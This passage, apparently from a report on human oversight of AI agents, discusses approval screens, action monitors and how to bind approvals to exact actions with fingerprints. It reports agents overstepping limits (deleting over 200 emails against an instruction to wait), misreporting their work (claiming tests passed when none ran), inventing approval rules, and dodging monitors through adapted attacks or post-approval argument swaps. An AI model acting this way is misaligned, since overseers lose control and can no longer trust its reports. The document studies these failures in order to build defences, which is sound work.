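1. Restate the user's intent. The top of the screen quotes the original restriction word for word.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, file and recipient from the monitor's record, and the system checks again if they change after the review.
3. Compose the consequence. One statement connects the pending action with the earlier steps that matter. In the invoice case, it tells the approver that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
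4. Keep every claim checkable. The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence.

The consequence statement appears directly above the buttons. The screen doesn't show the monitor's verdict, so the approver still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

### Adding information, then organising it

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens to make 12 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were harmful.

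| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjustment, the ledger's advantage was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the ledger may have made no difference. The evidence that it saved time is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1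 to 11.0.

The volunteers also became more cautious in general. They approved 110 of 120 harmless requests with the short description and 103 of 120 with the ledger. But the catch rate rose by 31 percentage points while false refusals rose by about 6, so most of the change came from volunteers better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The ledger seemed to help with 12-step tasks, where volunteers approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. It made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either format. These two sets of requests are small and overlap. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress a chain of steps too much, and that a small diagram of the file's history might work better.

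Even with only a bare description, the volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But reviewing was their only task, and half the requests were harmful, so the study is better evidence of which screen works better for attentive people than of how often busy people would catch harmful requests.

If only 5 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people still behaved as they did in the study, which is optimistic, reviewers would catch an average of 3.8 harmful requests with the ledger and 2.3 with the short description. With the ledger, they would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five hours longer on the reviews, if each took the median time. The volunteers also rated the ledger as much more work (43 against 27 on a standard workload scale). Detailed screens are therefore worth using only for a few important requests.

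### When the monitor misses something

The consequence statements in the study were all correct. A real monitor has to find the consequences itself, and Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately on 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions. It identified 107 of the harmful actions (38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" for two.

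They then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered, and tested it under harder conditions:

| Version or condition | Cumulative violations detected (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 |
| Without links between files | 48 | 6 |
| Without a memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 15 |
| Against attacks adapted to it | 60 | 5 |
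| With part of the record missing | 51 | 8 |

The monitor did worst without the earlier steps, as expected for violations that depend on them. Without the user's restriction, it missed more violations and raised three times as many false alerts, so a general warning about "sensitive data" is a poor substitute for the user's own rule.

Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns without asking anyone. The number of runs with harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

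Given these results, there is little reason to show a person clear violations, which the monitor can already judge. Hossain and colleagues propose that the gate handle those and that people receive the unknown cases, with the missing evidence stated. A person may know, for example, what the program in the middle did to `report.csv`. This would also reduce the number of prompts, but they did not test it.

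The seven missed violations are worrying because the approver would see a tidy statement that left out the harm, and might trust it more than a bare prompt. Nobody in the study saw a wrong or incomplete statement, so it doesn't measure how often people would notice one. The test was also fairly easy. It used scripted variations on 24 tasks and two small models, and the monitor could observe every tool except where part of the record was deliberately missing. Many real agents run programs that no such monitor can observe.

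Some evidence from automated reviewers suggests that seeing a command's observed effects improves judgement and doesn't merely encourage refusal. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with and without a report of each command's effects. With the report, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical harmless tasks. Without it, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

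### Clearer displays of an agent's steps

Many products show the approver a trace, a list of the agent's steps and comments, perhaps with screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find errors in traces, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser, and each study had 12 participants who worked at a large technology company.

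In the first study, participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display was used with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive.

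Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. This checks the plan but not what happened at each step, though it is a natural way to judge a colleague's work. Grigorev similarly found the agent's case for `terraform destroy` sensible, which it was, but the list of resources was wrong.

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that linked a checklist and the assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display. With only 12 participants, this is no real evidence of improvement. Participants who correctly identified an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.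 The interval around this difference in confidence only just excludes zero, so its size is uncertain.

The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent believed it had met, even if the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own reasoning. An approver could easily mistake a tick for independent confirmation. The researchers think the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence, though they didn't test a version without them.

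The Cumulative Consent Ledger also organised information for the reader, but it took its facts from a record that the agent didn't write. Confidence matched accuracy slightly better among its users than among people who read the log. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a clear layout makes people more confident in whatever it contains, including the agent's mistakes.

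Participants did value the list of assumptions. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay less. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but failed to find. A trace of completed steps doesn't clearly show either the assumptions or the failed searches.

### Reports that agents write about their own work

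A developer who leaves an agent working often returns to the agent's short report on what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with logs of the agents' tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Another language model's reconstruction of the types of action in the log, based on the report alone, scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

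Some omissions are unavoidable, because people don't want a report as long as the log. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. But the report on a bad session looks much like the report on a good one. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete when developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, which are often what the reader most wants to know. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained only file reads and text searches. Another agent reported that it had uploaded its changes, although its last relevant command only displayed them. These false reports may have been unintentional, but they could still mislead the person deciding whether to release the code.

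The study can't show how often such claims are false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching couldn't settle. In a sample of 99, the model accepted 66 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Nearly all of the disagreement came from the model accepting claims that the person rejected, which is a concern for anyone who plans to have a second model check an agent's report.

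Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports resembled the original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. That would be a serious problem for someone who approved the plan and later reads the report, but part of the pattern follows from how they measured it. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, no report can match the plan better than it matches the log. A report could therefore match the plan better than the log only in sessions where the agent had departed from the plan. The finding is a reason to compare the plan with the log, but it is weak evidence that agents rewrite what happened to fit the plan.

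### What to take from the agent and what to check

An approver needs some information that only the agent can supply, such as why it chose this action, what it assumed and what it couldn't find. The screen should include this information and label it as coming from the agent. If a false statement by the agent about a fact could lead the approver to allow an action they would otherwise refuse, that fact should come from another source.

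| What the approver needs | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| The task and its limits | The user's own words |
| The command, its target and any recipient | The tool call that the harness is holding |
| The effects | A preview that the agent didn't write |
| The origin of a file or script | A record of what each step read and wrote |
| Claims such as "tests pass" | The logged test run and its result |
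| Reasons, assumptions and failed searches | The agent, labelled as unchecked |

When agents paraphrase a user's limits, they can add limits of their own. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines summaries that agents write to pass on unfinished work, some of which contain approval requirements that nobody had set. In 46 cases, the agent had earlier connected approval with the action in its reasoning, often as a guess such as "I might need approval". The same loss of detail could just as easily remove a real limit, such as "summary totals only", which is why the Cumulative Consent Ledger quotes the user directly.

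An agent's explanation also helps a person decide what to check. If the shop's agent reports that it treats a year without a login as inactivity, the person can look for accounts that meet that rule but are clearly still in use.

### The shop's approval screen

The shop's developer would currently see something like this:

```
Remove inactive customer accounts
python3 cleanup.py --env prod

This command requires approval.
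[Allow once]  [Allow and don't ask again]  [Refuse]
```

The first line describes the agent's aim, and it would read the same if the script deleted every customer. The command names a script without showing its contents. The notice that the command requires approval is true of every prompt, much like Citibank's warning that money would leave the bank. The middle button could create a standing rule that also covers other scripts.

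Here is a better screen, using the results of the preview:

```
Your request    "Remove inactive customer accounts."
Effect          Permanently deletes 41,200 accounts from the
                live customer database
                Expected number: none given
Conflicts       1,300 accounts have open orders   (should be 0)
                85 accounts are under legal hold  (must be 0)
                [Show these accounts]
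Rule used       No login since 5 December 2025
Script          cleanup.py, written by the agent today
To undo         Restore the last backup (9 hours old, untested)
                Changes made since then would be lost
Not known       Whether the script contacts customers
Agent's reason  "These accounts are no longer in use."
                (not checked)
Command         python3 cleanup.py --env prod

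[Refuse]  [Send back: leave out the accounts in conflict]
Allow once: unavailable while accounts are under legal hold
```

The request appears in the user's own words, so the developer can see that nobody defined "inactive". The effect line gives the number of accounts and the system they are in, the sort of information Citibank's warning left out. The screen also shows "Expected number: none given", and without an estimate the developer can't tell whether 41,200 is reasonable. The harness could ask for a rough figure when the user sets the task, before anyone has seen the result. If the user had written "about 5,000", the screen could show the two numbers side by side.

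The conflicts come next because they are the strongest reasons to refuse. A pop-up like Citigroup's might have listed a separate warning for each account, over a thousand in all. Two totals are easier to read, and the developer can still open the full list. Each total is shown beside the value it should have, so nobody has to work out whether 85 is a lot. Whoever sets up the preview has to choose those values beforehand.

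The developer can still approve the deletion when a count marked "should be 0" is above zero, because they might know of a good reason to delete an account with an open order, such as a test order that nobody cancelled. The legal hold count is marked "must be 0", so the harness doesn't offer approval while any account on the list is under a legal hold.

The rule helps to explain the conflicts, because a customer with a monthly subscription could go a year without logging in and still have an order on the way. The line stating the rule should come from the script itself, not the agent's description of it. The next line shows the developer where the script came from. The agent wrote it today, so it may not have been reviewed by anyone.

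The undo line shows what damage a mistake would do, given the uncertainty about the backup. The unknown effect is on its own line, so it is hard to overlook. Citigroup's program displayed a warning that it couldn't calculate the order's value, but that warning was one of 711.

The agent's reason comes near the end, with a label, because a plausible reason can make people less inclined to look at the figures. None of these studies tested where the reason should go, so its position is a judgement. The command stays on the screen because a developer who can read it might notice something the preview missed.

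Two of the three original choices have changed. The harness no longer offers to stop asking, because approving this script is no reason to trust the next one. Refusing normally takes more effort than approving, so the harness also lets the developer send the agent a ready-made correction in one click. If the agent follows the correction, the next preview should show between 39,815 and 39,900 deletions, depending on how many accounts have both an open order and a legal hold. The developer could then approve that version of the script for those accounts. If the script or the accounts change before the script runs, the harness should check again and ask for a new decision.

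## Making sure that only the approved action runs

The shop's new approval screen shows what the cleanup would do if it ran at the moment the harness prepares the preview. After that, the agent may act without waiting for an answer, the action may change on its way from the screen to the database, or the customer records may change before the cleanup runs.

### When only the model knows it should ask

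In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails without asking. Yue sent instant messages ordering it to stop, but she couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

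Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". The real inbox was much larger than the test one, and Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", which suggests that the harness condensed the long session and dropped the instruction to wait. That would explain why weeks of testing on a small inbox didn't reveal the problem.

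Whatever the exact cause, the instruction was only text for the model to read, and nothing blocked a deletion if the model ignored it. The order to stop had the same weakness because it also went through the model.

An agent can ask for approval and still accept it from the wrong person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a case from a red-team study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation of a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner.

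### What the signers at Bybit approved

On 21 February 2025 attackers stole about $1.5 billion from a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The wallet paid out only after at least three people had signed a transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers got the signatures. They had altered the code of Safe{Wallet}, the web application that the signers used. The application worked normally until a Bybit signer approved a transaction from this wallet. The altered code then saved a copy of the real transaction, sent a different one to the signer's device, and put the original back once the signer had signed.

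The substituted transaction moved no money. It replaced the program controlling the wallet with one that the attackers controlled, and they then emptied it.

The signing device was the last place where someone could have noticed the tampering, but it didn't show the data in human-readable form. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) likewise blames the altered screen and "blind signing", in which a person signs data they can't interpret. Rivas and colleagues don't establish which devices the signers used. Even if a device had displayed each field, the main warning sign would have been an operation code of 1 instead of the usual 0, and Bybit had used code 1 for a legitimate transaction in January.

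The signatures were valid, and the wallet ran exactly what the three people had signed. But what they signed differed from what they had read, so checking the signatures against the transaction couldn't reveal the problem. All three had also relied on the same altered application. As with Citibank's three reviewers, the extra approvals offered little protection against a shared mistake.

Studies such as *Approval Laundering* (2026) have found that coding agents, too, can run a different action from the one approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited toolkits that developers use to build agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose behaviour they could measure, three tied the approval to the action that ran, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. The audit covered the mechanisms as documented, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

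### When the records change

An approval can also go out of date without an attacker. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a record changes after they have read it. In one task, an agent had to book a suitable clinic appointment. After the agent had seen a session's location, the test silently changed it in the clinic's records.

Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 cases when the review page showed nothing extra. A reminder to check, with a link to the record, raised this to 2 of 16. Showing the current location on the page raised it to 15 of 16.

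In another task, an insurance policy's limit changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 looked up the policy again without being prompted and got all 10 cases right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, and 9 of 10 when the page showed the current policy, although this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

These small experiments tested agents in one simulated workplace, so they can't show how often human approvers miss such changes. But an approver who read a figure an hour ago has much the same problem, and reminding a tired person to check that the figures are still current seems unlikely to solve it. It is safer for the harness to fetch the current values.

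### Tying the approval to the action

A harness can close these gaps in six steps:

1. Enforce the gate outside the model. The harness, or a separate program behind it, holds the password to the live system and runs nothing that needs approval until a person has answered. If the agent forgets that it should ask, the action still waits. The agent must have no other route, such as a copy of the password in a settings file.
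2. Fix the exact action. The harness writes out the tool, the target and every argument, and replaces shortcuts with the files they lead to. For a script it also records the contents, because `python3 cleanup.py --env prod` reads the same after someone edits the file.
3. Compute a fingerprint. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the data changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two actions with the same one.
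4. Let the approval cover only that fingerprint, once, for a limited time. The approver's screen must come from the same fixed action, or the fingerprint will faithfully protect something the approver never saw.
5. Recheck just before running. The harness compares the fingerprints and reads again the records on which the preview relied.
6. Ask again if anything material differs. Otherwise it runs the stored action.

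Kodathala and colleagues built a system like this, called ASU. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate machine and receives only a reference number. The gateway shows the action on the user's phone, where a passkey (a secret key that the phone keeps) signs a message containing the fingerprint. When the agent sends back the reference number, the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent sends altered arguments with the number, nothing runs.

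In simulated attacks that swapped an action's arguments after approval, every attack succeeded when the approval was not tied to the action, and none succeeded with ASU. No people took part in the simulations, but that hardly affects this result because the swap happens after the person clicks to approve.

ASU is more vulnerable to a trick like the one at Bybit. The passkey signs the fingerprint without displaying the action, so the user has to trust the approval page. Someone who altered that page could show one action and get a signature for another. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that asking on a phone was no safer than showing a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine, but their experiments never tampered with that machine's display. A separate device is most useful when the main screen shows the wrong action, but only if the device shows the real one in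 words the approver understands.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that use a web browser. The system reads the recipient, amount or file from the form the browser is about to submit, shows it outside the web page, and checks the action again at the moment of sending. A hostile page therefore can't write the approval prompt or change the payee after the click. In a test with 24 scenarios, where a program stood in for the approver, attacks succeeded at least 68% of the time without the system and never with it, while the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks.

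*Approval Laundering* proposes an approval record with seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the fingerprint of the arguments, the permitted scope and an expiry time. The harness keeps the record where the agent can't reach it. However, the trial version issues a record for any request it receives, without first checking that a person said yes, so a record could tie an action to an approval nobody gave.

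The expiry time should run from when the preview was generated, rather than from the click. Otherwise, if a prompt waits on someone's screen all weekend and they approve it on Monday, the approval counts as new even though the figures behind it are two days old. A short limit leaves less time for things to change, but it means asking people to approve again more often.

Rechecking can also produce needless questions if every difference counts. In the insurance task, the correct payment was

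approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit)

Before running an approved action, the harness should check whether its effects have changed since the approval, as well as the records. For a claim of $1,000 with a deductible of $200, the payment is still $800 if the limit drops from $1,500 to $900. If the limit drops to $600, the payment falls to $600, and the approver should decide again.

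### How payments already do this

Banks in the European Union must tie each approval to a specific payment, a requirement called dynamic linking. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets this rule for electronic payments that need strong customer authentication, such as a password combined with a phone. The payer must see the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. Under Article 4, the payment provider may accept a code only once.

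Article 5 also obliges the provider to protect the information on the payer's screen throughout the process. This kind of protection failed at Bybit, but even an accurate display of the amount and payee wouldn't have told the signers that they were giving away control of the wallet. It would have shown only an amount of zero and an unfamiliar address. For actions other than payments, someone has to work out which facts should take the place of the amount and payee.

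For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the named payees. This is difficult in practice, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, because one file may contain thousands of account numbers. A fingerprint of the complete file works for any number of accounts. It is also stricter, because it would change if someone swapped the amounts of a €10 payment and a €10,000 payment, even though the total and the payees would stay the same.

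The regulation lets providers skip the extra authentication for remote payments of up to €30, within limits on their total or number, and for payments to payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries. But creating or changing that list requires strong authentication. Coding agents could likewise require a stronger confirmation for "don't ask again" than for approving a single command.

These rules will change under a new payment services package, which the EU Council adopted on 29 October 2026, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The new regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication.

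Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, extends the idea to purchases by AI agents. In its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present begins with the agent filling a basket and the merchant signing a statement of its contents and price. A screen that no AI model may control shows this statement to the user, who signs a mandate, a digital authorisation containing the statement's fingerprint. Before completing the sale, the merchant recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one in the mandate. A second mandate ties the payment to the same basket. UCP, a commerce standard that uses AP2, presents this as a way to stop prices and terms from changing during the purchase.

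AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, and the agent then signs a specific purchase with its own key. The merchant checks that the purchase fits the limits. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. Signing limits in advance is much closer to setting a standing rule than to approving a particular purchase. Kodathala and colleagues found that in AP2's sample software, two payments that each fit a budget could together exceed it unless the developer kept a running total.

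Other payment bodies are working on this problem too. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys, names Mastercard's Verifiable Intent alongside Google's protocol. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised the agent to do.

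### When 41,200 accounts become 44,900

Suppose the shop resolves the conflicts without removing any accounts from its list, because the legal department lifts its hold and the open orders turn out to be finished ones that nobody had closed. On Saturday 5 December the developer approves the deletion of 41,200 accounts, and the harness schedules it for early Monday, when few customers are shopping. By then the number of accounts to be deleted has risen to 44,900.

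Nobody has changed the command or the script, so their fingerprints still match. But the script counts back one year from the day it runs, so its cut-off has moved from 5 to 7 December 2025. That adds 3,760 customers who last logged in between the two cut-offs. Sixty other customers have dropped off the list because they logged in over the weekend.

If the harness simply runs the script, it deletes 3,760 accounts that nobody approved. If it uses Saturday's list instead, it deletes 60 customers who have just come back. It should run the script inside a transaction that the script can't commit, as it did for the preview, and compare the deleted account numbers with the approved list. Since 3,760 of them aren't on it, the harness rolls the deletion back and asks again:

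```
Not run: the accounts have changed since you approved
Accounts to delete   41,200 on Saturday, 44,900 now
Added                3,760  (last login 5 or 6 December 2025)
                     210 of these have open orders (should be 0)
Dropped              60     (logged in since Saturday)

[Refuse]  [Delete only the 41,140 still on the approved list]
[Review the added accounts]
```

The added accounts need their own check for open orders and legal holds because Saturday's preview didn't include them. If the developer chooses the 41,140, the harness treats this as a new action with its own fingerprint.

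Comparing totals would not be enough. If 3,760 accounts had joined the list and 3,760 had left, the count would still be 41,200. But insisting on an identical list would be impractical in a busy shop, where one returning customer could cancel the approval and bring up yet another prompt. The shop has to decide beforehand which changes matter:

| Change since approval | Response |
|---|---|
| The script, an argument or the target differs | Cancel the approval and prepare a new preview |
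| The deletion includes accounts not on the approved list | Stop and ask about the additions |
| A few customers on the list have logged in | Leave them out and continue |
| An account on the list comes under a legal hold | Stop and ask again |
| The latest backup has failed | Stop and ask again |
| The approval has expired | Prepare a new preview and ask again |

The shop could have avoided most of this by making the cut-off date an argument of the script, such as `--before 2025-12-05`. The approval would then have fixed the date, and the list could only have shrunk over the weekend. The harness would still need to compare the accounts and commit the deletion in the same transaction, because a customer could otherwise log in between the check and the deletion.

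## Finding the person with the authority and the knowledge to decide

Before the shop's developer approved the deletion, the legal department had lifted its hold and someone in operations had checked the open orders. The developer could have clicked "allow" without either step if the screen had permitted it, because a harness normally sends its prompts to whoever started the agent. That person is easy to ask but may not be the right one to decide.

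### Permission, authority and knowledge

Technical permission is the ability to make a system carry out an action, for example by holding the database password. Formal authority is the right to decide whether it should happen, which comes from a job, a contract or the law. Knowledge of the case means the facts someone needs to judge this particular action. In the shop, different people have them:

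| Person | Can run the deletion | May decide about | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | How and when the script runs | What the script does |
| Legal counsel | No | Records under a legal hold | Which records the lawsuit needs |
| Operations manager | No | Open orders | How the shop handles unusual orders |
| Warehouse clerk | No | None of this | Whether a certain parcel has left |

A clerk may know more about an order than anyone else and still have no authority to decide what happens to the customer's account. A developer, on the other hand, can log in to the database even without counsel's agreement.

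*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. These protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The paper calls for a legal register of agents to close the gap between organisations. Within a single organisation, a list of who decides what would help a lot.

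### When the approver only confirms

Sending the request to legal counsel doesn't guarantee that counsel makes the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior has formal authority, and a subordinate investigates the options and recommends one. The paper calls the subordinate the "agent", meaning a person such as a division manager. To avoid confusion with AI agents, this section calls the superior the "approver" and the subordinate the "proposer".

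The approver learns what the options would do with probability *E*, and the proposer with probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the approver is informed, the approver picks the best option and confirms or overrules the proposer.
- If only the proposer is informed, the proposer recommends a favourite option and the approver accepts it.
- If neither is informed, the proposer recommends doing nothing and nothing happens.

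The proposer therefore really decides in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. Suppose counsel looks into one request in five (*E* = 0.2) and the proposer is nearly always informed (*e* = 0.9). The proposer then decides 72% of the time, counsel decides 20%, and nothing happens in the other 8%. Counsel's name is on every decision, including those that counsel only confirmed.

Such deference can be perfectly sensible. If *B* is the value of the best option to the approver, and *α* is the share of that value the approver can expect from the proposer's favourite, the approver's expected benefit before the cost of any effort is

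*B* × [*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α*]

When the approver and the proposer want much the same thing (*α* = 0.9), the approver gets 85% of the best possible result while investigating a fifth of the requests. When their aims differ (*α* = 0.3), that 85% falls to 42%. An approver who refused everything they hadn't investigated would get 20%, so in the model, following even a rather self-interested proposer is better than refusing by default.

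That conclusion depends on an uninvestigated proposal being, on average, no worse for the approver than doing nothing. Deleting records under a legal hold could be much worse. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the options would harm the approver. An uninformed approver should then withhold approval until the proposer supplies verifiable information that rules out the harmful option. This is a good rule for the shop's counsel, who doesn't need to understand the cleanup script. Counsel can insist on a database query showing that no account under a hold is on the list, and accept the rest.

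AI agents also fit the model badly because an uninformed proposer in the model admits ignorance and recommends doing nothing. Agents in Zhong, Liao and colleagues' 290 reports often carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, even after causing damage, so a confident proposal from an agent is weak evidence that *e* is high.

The model also suggests that approvers who weigh their effort sensibly will investigate less as agents get better, quite apart from any effect of habit. An approver gains (1 − *αe*) × *B* by becoming informed. With *α* at 0.9, improving the proposer from *e* = 0.5 to *e* = 0.9 cuts this gain from 55% of *B* to 19%. Approvers will also investigate less when they have too many decisions to make or when a decision is urgent.

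Adding approvers doesn't necessarily help. If *n* approvers share the benefit equally, extra effort by one of them makes a difference only when none of the others is informed, and that person receives only 1/*n* of the gain. With three approvers who each have a 20% chance of being informed, the reward for a little more effort is about a fifth of what a sole approver would get (0.8² ÷ 3 = 0.21). Aghion and Tirole show that extra approvers can make it less likely that anyone is informed, though the result reverses if each of them can learn a little easily but would find it hard to learn more. This is a second reason, besides the shared mistake at Citibank, to distrust multiple approvals, but it is a theory about rational people, and nobody has measured *E* for people who approve agents' actions.

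One of the model's arguments for delegation is that people put less work into a proposal if they expect a superior to overrule it, so a manager may gain by giving up the right to interfere. This hardly applies to an AI agent, which has no obvious reason to put in less work because a lawyer might refuse. The shop can therefore keep the decision with a person without worrying about the agent's motivation, though the developer might still become less motivated.

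### Moving the facts or moving the decision

If the person with the right to decide doesn't know the facts, an organisation can either inform that person or give the decision to someone who already knows them. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) compare the costs of the two options. They call knowledge "general" if it is easy to pass on, like a price or a quantity, and "specific" if it is hard to pass on, like an operator's feel for one machine's quirks.

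Passing on knowledge takes a lot of work because the recipient has to understand it well enough to act on it. The expert also has to explain far more than the recipient will ever use, because nobody knows beforehand which fact will matter. This is easy to miss after something has gone wrong, when the missing fact often looks as though someone could have passed it on in a sentence. An operations manager could easily tell the developer that one six-month-old order is a test, but would need far longer to teach the developer to recognise every kind of order that looks open and isn't.

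Moving the decision has a different cost, because the person who receives it has aims of their own. The organisation has to pay for checks on them and accept the bad decisions that the checks miss. Jensen and Meckling's rule is to move a decision towards the knowledge until the next step would add as much cost from conflicting aims as it saves from better information. Even then, they point out, the organisation will make some poor decisions because of conflicting aims and others because of poor information.

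The shop's two conflicts need different solutions. The accounts under a legal hold can be listed by account number, so the shop should connect that list to the preview. The open orders depend on what operations staff know about individual cases, so operations should decide what happens to them. Some of counsel's knowledge doesn't fit in a list either. If someone proposes to delete an account's marketing history but keep its invoices, only a person who knows the lawsuit can judge whether the hold allows it.

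A fixed prohibition avoids both problems, but the person who writes it doesn't know the cases it will later apply to, so it will block some good actions along with the bad ones. Jensen and Meckling therefore recommend prohibitions for behaviour that is almost never right, such as theft. Deleting records under a legal hold is also almost never right, which is why the approval screen marked that count "must be 0". A ban on deleting any account with an open order would also block the deletion of many accounts whose only open orders are abandoned tests.

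An organisation can also divide a decision. Jensen and Meckling, drawing on earlier work by Fama and Jensen, separate the right to initiate and carry out an action from the right to ratify and monitor it. The agent can propose the cleanup and the developer can run it, while the people responsible for its effects keep the right to approve it. For actions that are easy to reverse, Aghion and Tirole describe a looser arrangement in which the subordinate acts and the superior intervenes afterwards if the loss is large enough. That would suit corrections to product pages, but not a deletion that the shop can reverse only from an untested backup.

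### A warning that stopped on the way up

The facts may not reach the person in charge even when the experts speak plainly. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, traced it to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals failed to hold back hot gas.

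The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended not launching if the seals were colder than 53°F (about 12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, challenged their reasoning on a conference call. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

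According to the Commission's report, the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the recent problems with the seals, the company's original advice against launching, or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the launch officials had formal authority, but their chance of being informed about the seals (*E*) was close to zero. Other people had also removed the disagreement from the recommendation the officials received, so nothing in it prompted them to investigate.

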